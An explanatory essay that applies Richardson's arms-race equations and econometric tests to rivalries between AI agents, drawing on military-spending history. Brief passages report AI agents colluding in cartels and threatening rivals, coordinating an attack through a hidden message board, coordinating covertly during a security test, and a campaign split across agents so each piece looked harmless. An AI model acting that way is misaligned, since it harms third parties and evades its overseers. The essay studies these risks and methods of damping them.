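# Detecting, measuring and damping arms races between AI agents

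## What an arms race between agents is

An arms race is a process in which each party raises its effort, capability or hostility because the other has. The phrase dates from the nineteenth century, when it described states buying warships and guns to compete with each other. Biologists had borrowed it by 1940 for species that evolve against each other. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, which are programs, often built on a language model, that choose and carry out actions over many steps. The sporting metaphor is slightly misleading because arms races, unlike races in athletics, have no start or finish lines, a point that Smith (2020) takes from the historian Joseph Maiolo in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*.

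### Two rising lines are not enough

The main difficulty in identifying an arms race is showing that each side is building up because the other is. Two countries whose military budgets rise together for a decade may be reacting to each other. They may also both be responding to a third country, or replacing old equipment at the same time because the technology changed. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, who trace military spending in Greece and Turkey back to 1828, call the pattern in the figures a "mutual military buildup". They call it an arms race only when the analyst knows that it comes from competition between the two sides, and they hold that figures alone can never establish that.

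Some scholars doubt that the famous cases qualify as arms races. Smith quotes Dieter Senghaas, who called the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and attributed the growth of arsenals to the self-centred momentum of each country's own armaments policy.

Each side in an arms race must also react to the other. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, which is a rule for reacting to what they built. If those navies had ignored British building, Britain would only have been keeping pace with them.

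Suppose two agents submit jobs to the same server, and each has to ask the server for a free slot. Agent A asks once a second. Agent B keeps losing slots to A, so it starts asking twice a second. A then loses slots and goes to four times a second, and within a few minutes both are asking thirty times a second. This is an arms race because each agent speeds up in response to the other. Now suppose instead that neither agent looks at how its jobs are faring, and each follows an instruction to double its request rate every minute as its deadline nears. A chart of the two rates could look identical in both cases. The difference shows only if someone holds B at one request a second, because A then stops speeding up in the arms race but continues under the deadline instruction. Build-up that would happen even if the other party stood still is called internal growth, and telling it apart from reaction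 is the hard part of the subject.

The example does not depend on what the agents want. Nioutsikos and colleagues, who write about governments, have historians look for motives. For software, we can replace that search with a causal question: would A have done less if B had done less? *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, similarly uses words like "competing" and "colluding" to describe patterns of behaviour, without implying human-like intent.

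The server example has a real counterpart. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes agents that managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with small programs that polled it 30 times a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. The paper classes this as a failure of conformity, in which copies of one model meet the same situation and do the same thing. It gives the final polling rate but not the order in which the agents sped up, so this may have been a race or many near-identical programs each making the same bad choice on its own.

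### Why parties that prefer restraint build up anyway

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by "defecting", whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. In an invented example, each agent gets ten jobs a minute through the server if both poll slowly. If only one polls fast, it gets fourteen through and the other gets three. If both poll fast, the server wastes capacity answering them and each gets five. Each agent does better by polling fast, whether the other polls slowly (fourteen against ten) or fast (five against three), so if both pick their best reply, they get five each instead of ten.

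Smith describes the choice between arming and not arming in the same terms. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis used the game to work out what makes restraint more likely. Each side is more likely to hold back when it would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting the other, when mutual restraint brings large benefits and mutual defection harms both, and when it expects the other to hold back. An operator could change most of the numbers in the server example by setting a rate limit.

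The security dilemma can start a race even when neither side hopes to gain at the other's expense. Jervis defines it as the situation in which policies that increase one state's security tend to decrease that of others. For example, an agent might lock its files to stop other processes from overwriting them. A second agent that needs to edit those files loses access, cannot tell whether the lock is a precaution or an attack, and may lock something in return. In an Anthropic experiment with conflicting tasks, the models quickly interpreted each other's work as deliberate obstruction. A note explaining the lock might help, but a rate limit would not.

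Scholars disagree about how far the security dilemma can be eased. They once hoped to ease it by distinguishing defensive weapons from offensive ones, but Nioutsikos and colleagues report that interest in the debate faded because nobody could settle which weapons were which. Jervis thought the dilemma operates less strongly under some conditions. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face it and that it almost always makes them compete. Neither position automatically applies to software agents. A designer can change the agents' payoffs, or what they know about each other, and observe the effect.

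### Chases, generations and first strikes

In a symmetric arms race, both sides build up the same thing, as when two navies add warships or two bidding agents raise their bids. In an asymmetric race they build different things, as castle designers and makers of siege equipment did. Dawkins and Krebs (1979) draw this distinction in *Arms races between and within species*. They expect asymmetric races mostly between species, such as foxes and rabbits, and symmetric races mostly within a species, such as males competing for females. A race between an attacking agent and a defending agent is asymmetric, which makes the two sides hard to compare because break-in attempts per hour and patches per hour are different units and can't be subtracted from each other.

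The sides may also be under unequal pressure to adapt. A fox chasing a rabbit is running for its dinner, while the rabbit is running for its life. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle, and conclude that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. The pressure on two agents can be just as unequal. A strong response from one is no evidence of a strong response from the other, so an analyst has to estimate A's reaction to B and B's reaction to A separately.

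An arms race also takes place over a longer time than a single encounter. Neither the fox nor the rabbit evolves during one chase. Over many generations, foxes get better at catching rabbits and rabbits get better at escaping, so the race is between the two lineages. Dawkins and Krebs draw the same distinction in military terms, between one submarine hunting one ship and submarine designers learning from earlier failures.

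AI agents can race within one session, outbidding or sabotaging each other while their underlying models stay the same. They can also race across versions, when developers retrain or rewrite an agent after it loses, or train it against rivals from the start. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how this kind of co-adaptation helped the Go program AlphaGo reach superhuman play and led simple agents in a game of hide-and-seek to sophisticated tool use. Such races do not always escalate unchecked. The survey also cites work on spoofing, a way of misleading other traders, in which the tactic kept adapting to evade improving detectors but became less effective each time. A log of one session will not contain a race between versions, and the agents' logs will not record the developers' part in that race.

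Some contests never become a long race because one side strikes first. After the Greek navy beat the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government set out to buy two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later, so the Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and the staff officer Ioannis Metaxas began seriously considering going to war before the Ottoman ships came. Nioutsikos and colleagues, who describe this case, write that the outbreak of the First World War prevented that war because Britain confiscated the Ottoman dreadnoughts for its own fleet. Procurement figures would show the orders but not the war plan. Similarly, if an agent revokes its rival's access in its first minute, the data would show one spike and then no further activity, and a method that looks only for slow, mutual escalation would score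 the session as calm.

The absence of an arms race can also be a bad sign, because the agents may be colluding. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to work together; and collusion, where agents cooperate although they ought to compete. An arms race is a form of conflict, the opposite of collusion. A measure that damps rivalry too much can therefore produce a cartel, as when two sellers' agents end a price war by no longer undercutting each other and their customers pay more.

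Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review also from the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that training against one of these failures can cause another. After Anthropic trained its model Claude to resist adversarial agents, Claude both formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated vending business. This suggests that developers can't simply trade one failure off against the other.

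Some feedback loops belong in neither category. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each adjusting its price in response to the other, drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Hammond and colleagues call the episode amusing and harmless, which seems right. Neither program was gaining capability or doing anything hostile to the other.

"Escalation" here always means a rise in the severity of what the parties do to each other. Work on AI also uses the word for an agent passing a task or decision to a human, as when Reid and colleagues write that "human-paced escalation" cannot keep up with agents. A third sense comes from psychology, where "escalation of commitment" means persisting with a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. A search of agent logs for "escalate" can return all three senses, which makes them easy to confuse, and an agent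 that escalates to a human is often taking the most peaceable option it has.

### Why the question comes up now

Most of this was true of rivals long before AI agents existed. According to Hammond and colleagues, agents differ because software is easy to copy and acts quickly, so networks of agents may be much larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people. Competition also favours agents that act faster than their human overseers, which leaves people less time to break a feedback loop. The survey lists feedback loops among its main risks and cites Lewis Fry Richardson on how they lead to war. Richardson was a physicist whose equations for arms races are still the usual starting point.

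Many agents also run on the same few models, because only well-resourced companies can afford to train the best ones. Copies of one model behave much more alike than people usually do. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a shared programming project, 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, where the agents could talk, they all settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time. This gives little support to the hope of some decision theorists that an agent facing a copy of itself will reason that the copy will choose as it does, and so choose restraint. It is only one game, and agents from different developers would presumably vary more. Still, such similarity can mislead anyone trying to detect a race, because two copies that escalate at the same time without reacting to each other produce the same pair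 of rising lines on a graph as a race would.

Agents have already met and influenced each other outside the settings their developers intended. Anderson's review covers three prominent incidents. OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model coordinated through public code repositories during a security test. A hacking group split a spying campaign among several Claude agents so that each piece looked harmless. None of these was an arms race, and if anything they were closer to collusion. They are evidence that agents affect one another, which a race requires, but of little else. Deliberate connections between agents were also still rare in mid-2026, when Reid and colleagues consulted companies about their use of agents. For now, evidence about races has to come largely from experiments and simulations.

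That is less of a handicap than it sounds, because an experimenter can copy an agent, reset it, and run it again against a rival frozen at any level. Nobody can rerun 1913 with the Ottoman navy held at a fixed size. The work starts with a model of the loop that expresses how strongly A reacts to B as a number. The next steps are to collect data from the agents in a form that fits the model, test whether A is reacting to B or the two are merely rising together, and judge whether the race will settle or run away and how much harm it does. Damping, meaning any change that weakens the loop or limits how far it can go, comes last. An operator who skips the test and slows B down to calm A will achieve nothing if A was only following its deadline.

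## Writing the race down as equations

Richardson, a Quaker, began describing the causes of war in equations while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. He published his arms race model in 1919, but as Smith recounts, it reached a wide audience only in 1960, after his death. It has two equations:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here x and y are the two parties' levels of arms, and dx/dt is how fast x is changing. For AI agents, x could be a request rate, a bid or the severity of an agent's actions.

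For the two agents competing for slots on a server, x and y are their requests per second, and time is in minutes. The term ky is agent A's reaction to agent B. If k is 0.6, every request per second that B makes raises A's rate by 0.6 requests per second each minute. The term −αx reduces A's rate in proportion to that rate. Richardson called this fatigue and had in mind the expense of keeping up defences. For an agent, it could be a fee per request. The constant g pushes A's rate regardless of either agent's current rate, for example because A has jobs to submit whether or not B exists. Richardson called it grievance and gave it a negative value for a contented country. In the second equation, l, β and h play the same roles for B.

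*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, applies the equations to disarmament. If both levels and both grievances are zero, the levels stay at zero. If two countries scrap their weapons but keep their grievances, dx/dt equals g, and they start to rearm at once. Richardson suspected that much of what people put down to aggressive intentions (g or h) was "really only defensiveness" (k or l).

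Levels can also go below zero, because Richardson defined x as threat minus cooperation. He measured it as a country's defence budget minus its exports to the other side. The same subtraction is possible for agents if a log records both their hostile and their helpful acts.

### Where a race settles and when it runs away

At the balance point neither level is changing, so both rates are zero. The first equation then gives x = (ky + g)/α and the second gives y = (lx + h)/β. Substituting one into the other gives:

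x₀ = (βg + kh)/(αβ − kl)

y₀ = (αh + lg)/(αβ − kl)

Suppose both reaction coefficients are 0.6, both damping coefficients are 1 and both grievance terms are 2. Each agent would settle at 2 requests a second if the other sent none, but at 5 requests a second when they react to each other.

A balance point matters only if the agents return to it after a disturbance. Let X and Y be the agents' distances from balance. The constants cancel, which leaves dX/dt = kY − αX and dY/dt = lX − βY. If both distances grow or shrink at a common rate λ, these equations require (λ + α)(λ + β) = kl, and therefore:

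λ = ½[−(α + β) ± √((α − β)² + 4kl)]

With positive damping, one of these rates is always negative. The other is negative exactly when αβ is greater than kl, in which case every disturbance dies away. The rates for the server pair are −1.6 and −0.4 a minute. Doubling both reaction coefficients to 1.2 would raise the second rate from −0.4 to +0.2, and the agents would accelerate without limit.

Dividing the condition by αβ shows that the race settles if the loop gain, kl/(αβ), is below 1. The loop gain doesn't include the grievance terms, so removing a grievance can't make an unstable race stable, though it lowers the level at which a stable race settles.

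An experimenter can measure the loop gain by holding each agent's level fixed in turn. With B held at y, A settles at (ky + g)/α, so raising B by one unit makes A settle k/α higher. Likewise, holding A and raising it by one unit makes B settle l/β higher. The product of these two settled responses is kl/(αβ), the loop gain, so an analyst can find out whether a pair will run away without knowing any of the four coefficients separately.

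The product has no units either, which helps with asymmetric races. An attacker might make 3 extra break-in attempts per patch, and a defender might issue 0.2 extra patches per attempt. The loop gain is then 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

A race with a loop gain below 1 can still consume a lot of resources. Suppose B gets enough extra work to raise its settled rate by one request a second if A did not react. In the server pair, A responds by adding 0.6 requests a second, B then adds another 0.36, and so on. B's total rise is 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.6 requests a second. With a loop gain of 0.9, it would be 10.

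This analysis assumes positive damping. The agent that doubles its request rate every minute because of a deadline, ignoring its rival, has k = 0 and α = −0.69. Its loop gain is zero, but it still runs away. Such an agent never settles when its rival holds steady, so it has no settled response to measure. An experimenter has to check that each agent settles before multiplying their responses to get the loop gain.

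If the loop gain is above 1 and both grievances are negative, the balance point becomes a tipping point. For example, two identical agents with reactions of 1.5, damping of 1 and grievances of −2 balance at 4. They race if both start above 4 and decline to zero if both start below it. The lecture notes use this case to show that two contented parties can still end up in an arms race, though something must first push them high enough. Richardson interpreted the growth of European military budgets before 1914 in much the same way.

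In practice, no level grows forever. Richardson suggested that runaway growth could end in war, and Smith points out that it could in principle end in bankruptcy instead. For software, it would probably end when a budget runs out or a server crashes.

Economists still use equations of this kind. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model attackers and defenders who both use AI. Their model has a boundary between a contained race and a runaway one, but their numbers are only illustrative.

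### The $23.7 million book

The Amazon pricing programs that drove a biology book to nearly $24 million are a rare case in which both sides' rules are known. The biologist Michael Eisen worked them out by watching the prices, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), and the AI Incident Database has a copy of his account. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

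The programs jumped straight to their targets instead of drifting towards them, so each multiplier is already a settled response. The loop gain is their product:

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and they doubled every 2.9 rounds.

The arithmetic matches the prices Eisen saw. At the end of his second day of watching, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at this rate bring that price to within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak, which came on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97. If both rules had then kept running, bordeebook's price would have returned to the peak in about 51 rounds.

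Neither rule looks dangerous by itself. Undercutting a competitor by a fraction of a per cent normally lowers prices. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered one, which would make a 27 per cent markup a sensible margin. But with profnath pricing at 0.9983 of its rival, any markup above 0.17 per cent would have made both prices rise. Any smaller markup would have made them fall slowly towards zero, because neither rule contained a constant such as the cost of the book.

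The loop gain doesn't measure how long a round takes. At one round a day, the sellers had about seven weeks to notice the price climbing from $134.97. Two agents that repriced every second would raise it by the same amount in under a minute.

### Three agents or more

Two agents that settle when paired may run away when a third joins them, a possibility Smith mentions for countries. Suppose a third agent joins the server pair, with the same damping of 1 and the same reaction of 0.6 to each rival. Every pair still has a loop gain of 0.36, so all three pairs would pass if the agents were tested two at a time. But each agent now reacts to two others, so when all three rise together, the push is 1.2 against a damping of 1. The largest growth rate is −1 + 1.2 = +0.2 a minute, and any disturbance doubles about every three and a half minutes.

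Martins (2021), in *Revisiting the Arms Race Richardson’s Model*, gives the largest growth rate for n identical parties as −α + (n − 1)k, where α is the damping and k is the strength of each party's reaction to each rival. With damping of 1 and a reaction of 0.1, ten agents would settle and twelve would not. Martins concludes that no international system can stay stable with an arbitrary number of actors, but this follows only if each party reacts to every newcomer as strongly as it reacted to its old rivals. An agent that responds to the average of its rivals, or only to the most active one, does not react more strongly as their number grows. Before extrapolating from two agents to fifty, an analyst would have to find out whose behaviour each agent responds to.

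*A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) also treats three identical parties, but it requires only that damping exceed reaction. The server trio meets that condition and still escalates without limit, because each party reacts to two rivals, so damping has to be more than twice the reaction to each one.

When the agents have different coefficients, the analyst puts them all into a square table, with each agent's reactions along its row and its own damping, as a negative number, on the diagonal. Standard software can find the table's eigenvalues, which are the growth rates of the whole group. If any eigenvalue has a real part above zero, the race escalates without limit.

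Some cases are simple enough to solve by hand. Before the First World War, Britain's rule was to match the next two largest navies combined. Suppose each of those navies had responded to Britain but not to the other. All three fleets would have grown without limit if each of the other two navies had added more than half a ship for every British one.

A third party can also restrain two rivals. Beckmann and colleagues model a peacekeeper that gets more involved as the rivals escalate, and whose involvement lowers both rivals' levels. In their example, the rivals have damping of 0.05 and a reaction of 0.1, giving a loop gain of 4, which would normally cause runaway escalation. With an equally responsive peacekeeper, the levels rise and fall in cycles that do not grow. A monitor that throttles two agents as they speed up might have the same effect, though an operator would presumably want the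 agents to settle down rather than keep cycling.

### Reacting to the gap, and reacting late

Richardson also considered parties that react to the difference between their levels:

dx/dt = K(y − x) − αx + g = Ky − (α + K)x + g

The same number K now appears in both the reaction and the damping. If B's matching coefficient is L, the loop gain is KL/((α + K)(β + L)). This is below 1 however large K and L are, as long as at least one side has some damping of its own, because each party is only trying to catch up and the urge disappears as the gap closes. According to the lecture notes, Richardson called this rivalry, as opposed to fear. He did not doubt that it had some effect, but he rejected it as an adequate description of nations because arms races do occur.

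A runaway occurs only if at least one party aims to exceed its rival by a percentage, as bordeebook did. Aiming for a fixed lead is less dangerous. If two agents each try to bid $5 more than the other, the $5 only adds to the grievance terms. The bids settle if there is some damping, but with none the loop gain is exactly 1 and they climb at a steady pace.

Richardson's parties react instantly, which no real party does. Hill (1978), in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*, had both parties act on out-of-date levels and calculated how long the delay could be before the balance broke down. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, showed that Hill's limit was three times too long. When αβ is greater than kl, the correct limit is:

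τ = π[(α + β) − √((α + β)² − 4(αβ − kl))] / [4(αβ − kl)]

For the server pair this comes to 0.98 minutes, whereas Hill's condition would have allowed 2.9 minutes. With a longer delay, the agents overshoot the balance point, correct too late and overshoot further in the other direction. Faria and Martynyuk also prove that lengthening the delay never restores stability.

They conclude that beyond some reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it. This seems too strong, because their equations delay each party's knowledge of its own level as well as of its rival's. Suppose instead that A and B each know their own rate at once and learn only the other's late. The growth rates then have to satisfy (λ + α)(λ + β) = kl·e^(−2λτ). For a disturbance that does not shrink, the left side has a size of at least αβ and the right side at most kl. If αβ is greater than kl, the two sides can't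 be equal, so every disturbance shrinks however long the delay.

This second version seems closer to most software agents, which know what they have just done. Delayed information about a rival would then never destabilise an otherwise stable pair. It wouldn't stabilise an unstable pair either, although the race would grow more slowly. The 2026 limit would apply to an agent that regulates itself by an out-of-date reading, such as one from a spending meter that updates once an hour.

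### When building more makes building easier

In Richardson's equations, a graph of each party's settled level against the other's is a straight line. The two lines cross once or, if they are parallel, not at all, so a pair has at most one balance point. Brito and Intriligator (1999), in *Increasing returns to scale and the arms race*, argue that software and electronics have given weapons production increasing returns to scale, meaning that output grows faster than the resources put in. There can then be several stable balance points, with both parties better off at a lower one. AI agents look like a strong case of increasing returns, since a working attack script may take hours to write but almost no effort to copy.

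A response that steepens as the level rises can give a race more than one stable level. In an invented example, each of two identical agents settles at 1 + 10y²/(36 + y²) requests a second when its rival's rate is y. The response is weak at low rates, then steepens, then flattens as the agent approaches its hardware limit of 11 requests a second. The agents balance when both send 2, 3 or 6 requests a second. The loop gain is 0.81 at 2 and 0.69 at 6, so both points are stable. At 3 it is 1.14, so that point is unstable. If both agents start a little above 3, they end at 6, and if both start a little below 3, they end at 2.

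A temporary limit can therefore have a permanent effect. If an operator held both agents below 3 for long enough and then lifted the limit, the agents would stay near 2. Brito and Intriligator argue for arms control on the same grounds, as a way to move both parties to a lower balance point. With Richardson's straight lines and a loop gain below 1, the agents would climb back to where they had been. The curve also makes measurement harder, because a loop gain measured at low rates may not hold at higher ones.

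Increasing returns favour whichever side is already ahead. Smith notes that this gives the weaker side a reason to switch to other means, such as terrorist attacks. An agent that can't match its rival's request rate might likewise try to revoke the rival's access.

### Parties that stop to think

Richardson described his equations as what people would do "if they did not stop to think". The parties neither plan nor ask how the other will respond. The economist Michael Intriligator tried to supply the missing reasoning. His *Some simple models of arms races* (1964) recast Richardson's model as a pair of reaction curves, each giving the best stock of weapons for one side given the other's stock. He later derived equations of Richardson's type from the best strategies for fighting a nuclear war. On this reading, a positive k may result from calculation rather than fear or habit.

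An arms race is not necessarily more stable when the rivals calculate their moves. Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, describe countries that divide their income between consumption and weapons to do as well as possible over time. If the countries are short-sighted, the balance is stable, as in Richardson's model. If they predict a rival's future stock of weapons from how fast it is arming, and plan for that, the balance may not be stable.

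For example, suppose each agent in the server pair reacts to where its rival will be in T minutes if the present trend continues (y + T·dy/dt). A stable balance then requires both klT² and the loop gain to be below 1. With reaction coefficients of 0.6, a balance that is stable when the agents react only to the present becomes unstable when they look more than 1 minute 40 seconds ahead. Each agent expects the other's rise to continue, and its response to that forecast drives the other higher.

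An agent might also ignore its rival's level and react only to changes in it. Beckmann and colleagues work out this variant, in which each party drifts back to its own usual level once the other stops moving. Stability depends only on the two reaction coefficients, and a product below 1 is enough to ensure it. If an experimenter raised the rival to a new level and held it there, the agent would jump and then drift back. A held-rival test would therefore have to record the jump as well as the settled response, which would be zero.

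Foresight can also restrain a race, because an agent that expects its rival to match every increase has less reason to make one. No positive value of k can represent this effect. In *Arms Races*, Intriligator and Brito (2000) suggested the theory of repeated games, in which players meet repeatedly and learn about each other, as a possible foundation for a better model.

It isn't obvious which of these descriptions fits an agent built on a language model. The agent may follow a trend in one session and reason about retaliation in the next because someone changed a line in its instructions. Richardson's coefficients are constants, so an estimate of k from one set of runs holds only while the agent keeps responding the same way.

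## What happened when the equations were fitted to military data

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War. He treated France and Russia as one party and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, and compared their defence budgets, which *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* gives in millions of pounds:

| Year | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | Total |
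|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 |
| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 |

The alliances were of similar size, so he assumed that they had the same reaction coefficient, k, and the same damping coefficient, α. Adding his two equations together then gives:

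d(x + y)/dt = (k − α)(x + y) + g + h

If the model is right, a graph of the yearly rise in total spending against the total should be a straight line with a slope of k − α. The total rose by 5.6 between 1909 and 1910 and stood at 202 halfway between them, so the first point is (202, 5.6). The other three are (209.85, 10.1), (226.8, 23.8) and (263.85, 50.3). All four lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 0.73 a year, which Richardson called a "marvelously good fit". A positive slope means k is larger than α, so the race was running away.

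The line reaches zero growth at a total of about £195 million. Richardson took this to be the amount of defence spending that the goodwill between the alliances could just offset. That reading depends on defining x as threat minus cooperation, as Richardson (1938) did in *The Arms Race of 1909–13* to account for trade, travel and correspondence between the two groups. Actual spending in 1909 was about £4 million above £195 million. The excess then roughly doubled every year, to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million.

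### Why the fit proves so little

A line has two adjustable numbers, so four points provide only two independent checks on the fit. Even so, these points fit too well for luck to be a likely explanation. The bigger problem is that the slope gives only the difference between k and α. The same graph, with its slope of 0.73, could come from a k of 1 and an α of 0.27, which would be an intense arms race with a loop gain of about 14, or from a k of 0 and an α of −0.73, in which case each alliance's spending grew by itself and neither reacted to the other. Smith makes the same objection more generally, pointing out that exponential growth can come from a military-industrial complex inside each country or from both countries responding to a third.

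Adding the alliances' spending together also hides what each one did. Germany spent slightly less in 1911 than in 1909, while combined French and Russian spending rose from 115.3 to 127.8. German spending then rose by 40 per cent in 1913.

Fitting Richardson's two equations separately to the same budgets, one for each alliance, gives reaction coefficients of about −0.8 for France and Russia and −0.2 for Germany and Austria-Hungary. Both damping coefficients are also negative. These estimates are unreliable because each equation has three unknowns and only four data points. Taken literally, they mean that each alliance built up because of its own arms and held back because of the other's, which is the opposite of Richardson's theory. Yet added together, the two equations still give the same closely fitting line. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, likewise notes that the pre-war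 figures count against the two-party model.

The graph also fits data other than arms spending. In *The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process*, Lowe and Alcock (1969) replaced total spending with total casualties and again found a straight line, with one sharp change of slope. They linked the change to the Tonkin incident of August 1964 and to the Pleiku incident of February 1965, after which the United States began bombing North Vietnam. They considered the hypothesis confirmed. However, anything that grows by a constant percentage, such as savings at a fixed interest rate, gives a straight line on this kind of graph.

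### Does one side's past help to predict the other's?

Later researchers looked for a test that would separate reaction from parallel growth. One candidate is Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. To apply it to Greece and Turkey, an analyst first forecasts Greek spending from past Greek spending alone. The analyst then adds past Turkish spending to the forecast:

Gₜ = a + b·Gₜ₋₁ + c·Tₜ₋₁ + error

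Here G and T are Greek and Turkish spending, and t is the year. If c differs from zero by more than chance would explain, Turkish spending "Granger-causes" Greek spending. The analyst then swaps the countries and repeats the test, because Greece may react to Turkey without Turkey reacting to Greece.

This improves on comparing two rising lines. If each country's budget grows by 5 per cent a year, its own past budgets already predict its future ones, and the other country's budget adds nothing to the prediction.

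The test still measures only prediction, so it can mislead about which country is responding to the other. If both countries respond to a third, but Greece does so a year sooner, Greek spending will help to predict Turkish spending even if Turkey pays no attention to Greece. Expectations can also reverse the apparent order. If Turkey hears that Greece plans to buy ships and buys its own first, the test will suggest that Greece followed Turkey. And if countries react within months, yearly budgets may not show who moved first.

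Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, applied causality tests from time-series research to twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly described as racing. In most pairs, they found each side's spending to be independent of the other's. In the rest they found some dependence, but not in the form that Richardson's equations require. A finding of independence may only mean that the data were too few or too coarse to reveal a reaction. Still, most of these standard examples failed the test, so a pair's reputation as an arms race is poor evidence that it was one.

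Beckmann and colleagues had far more data because they used daily events instead of yearly budgets. They studied Ethiopia and Eritrea before, during and after their war of 1998–2000, with each act scored from −10 to 10 for how it affected relations. In all three periods, each side's daily scores helped to predict the other's, which suggests that the two sides were reacting to each other. But if damping were at work, a side's own accumulated score should also have helped to predict what it did next. It did not, so they rejected the model.

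Even the apparent reaction may partly reflect how the data were collected. The database relies on news reports, so if journalists cover a border more closely for a week, both sides will seem more active. Computer logs can have the same problem if a system records more detail when it is busy.

Beckmann and colleagues also simulated three parties that react to changes in each other's hostility. They drew the coefficients at random, and only 13 of 100 runs in one example settled down. This isn't evidence that real trios rarely settle, because there is no reason to think real coefficients are random.

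### Budgets that drift together

Military budgets tend to rise or fall for years at a time, with no fixed level to which they return. Two unrelated series of this kind can easily look correlated, because each moves in one direction for long stretches. An ordinary regression of one on the other may then show a strong relationship where there is none.

Two wandering series are cointegrated if some combination of them keeps returning to a steady value. For example, Greek and Turkish spending would be cointegrated if Greek spending always drifted back to about half of Turkish spending, however far both had moved. At least one country would have to adjust whenever the ratio slipped, and the analyst could see which one did. If only Greece adjusts, Greece is following Turkey and there is no mutual race. The two series may also be cointegrated if Greek spending tends to fall when Turkish spending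 rises, but then the countries are hardly racing.

Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found some form of cointegration between the Greek and Turkish military budgets, but not the kind that a Richardson race would produce. Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, treated each year as a game in which each country chose a high or a low share of military spending, and found no mutual dependence. These results are surprising because both governments have openly bought weapons with each other in mind. Perhaps each country reacted to the other by changing which weapons it bought and where it put them, while hardly changing how much it spent.

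India and Pakistan are the best example of the equations fitting military data. *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) discusses evidence of a fairly stable action-reaction relationship between their military budgets, measured in constant dollars, from 1962 to 1997. The relationship then seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear, so a forecast of the next decade based on it would have failed when it mattered most. Nuclear weapons change what a country needs from its other forces, so there is no reason to expect the old coefficients to still hold.

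Some researchers tried to get round the shortage of data by pooling figures from many countries. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2007), in *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries*, question whether it makes sense to speak of an arms race in such data. Countries with heavily armed neighbours may spend more than countries with peaceful neighbours, but that difference doesn't show that any country raised its spending because a neighbour did.

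### Counting tanks instead of money

Budgets are an especially poor guide in the Middle East, where countries received many of their weapons as aid or gifts. Rattinger (1976), in *From War to War to War*, therefore counted the tanks, combat aircraft and warships of Israel, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Syria. He also scored the weapons' capability by multiplying speed, payload and combat radius, and counted soldiers for the later years. He analysed the two periods between wars, 1956 to 1967 and 1967 to 1973, separately in case the countries had changed how they reacted.

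Many of the reactions he initially found disappeared when he corrected for autocorrelation. Errors are autocorrelated when, for example, a prediction that is too low one year tends to be followed by another that is too low. This is common in arms data, and it distorts estimates especially when an equation uses last year's level to predict this year's. Suppose half of any disturbance to a country's arsenal carries over to the next year, and so does half of each year's error. In the simplest case, with no rival in the equation, the standard method will estimate the carry-over as 0.8 instead of the true 0.5, and collecting more years of data will not fix this.

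More than three-quarters of Rattinger's equations had enough autocorrelation to need correcting. Before the correction, Israel seemed to be building tanks in response to Egypt and Jordan, but this effect almost disappeared afterwards. The correction also revealed a reaction that the first method had missed. Before 1967, each additional Egyptian combat aircraft was associated with about 0.43 additional Israeli ones a year later.

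Overall, he found a partly mutual race before 1967. After 1967, Israel reacted to its neighbours, but they mostly did not react to Israel, except that Israel and Syria raced each other in missile boats and other major warships.

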